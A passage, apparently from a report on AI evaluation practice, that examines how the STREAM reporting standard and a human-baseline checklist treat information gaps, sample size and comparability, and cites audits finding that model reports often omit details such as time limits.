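These criteria would reveal only some information gaps. "Resources available" clearly covers web access and AI tools. The criteria don't separately list clarifying questions or familiarity with the particular task, so these will be reported only if the developer considers them important differences. *STREAM* could fix this by adding one item for the questions people asked and the answers they got, and another for what they knew about the task beforehand. *STREAM* grades the reporting, not the evaluation itself,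 so a study with a large information gap could still earn full credit by disclosing it.

For more guidance, *STREAM* refers readers to a 2025 checklist for human baselines by Wei and colleagues. It cites their work on several points that matter here:

- On expertise, reports sometimes describe a model as better than the average human without saying which humans they mean.
- On comparability, researchers sometimes shorten or change a test for people to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare.
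- On sample size, researchers should ideally calculate how many people they need before recruiting them, because human baselines in machine learning are often too small.

A calculation of that kind would have shown that AppSci-Bench's two people per task could not settle a difference of a few points.

Reporting in practice falls well short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with *STREAM* and found that they differed noticeably from its criteria. The gaps were starker in *HumanVQA*'s audit of image benchmarks. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, 47 gave a numerical score for people, but nearly all omitted time limits and only one gave the screen resolution. Stating a time limit takes one sentence, so effort can't explain why so many reports leave it out. The comparison of model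 reports suggests that developers could improve quickly by copying their peers' best practices and using *STREAM* as a checklist.
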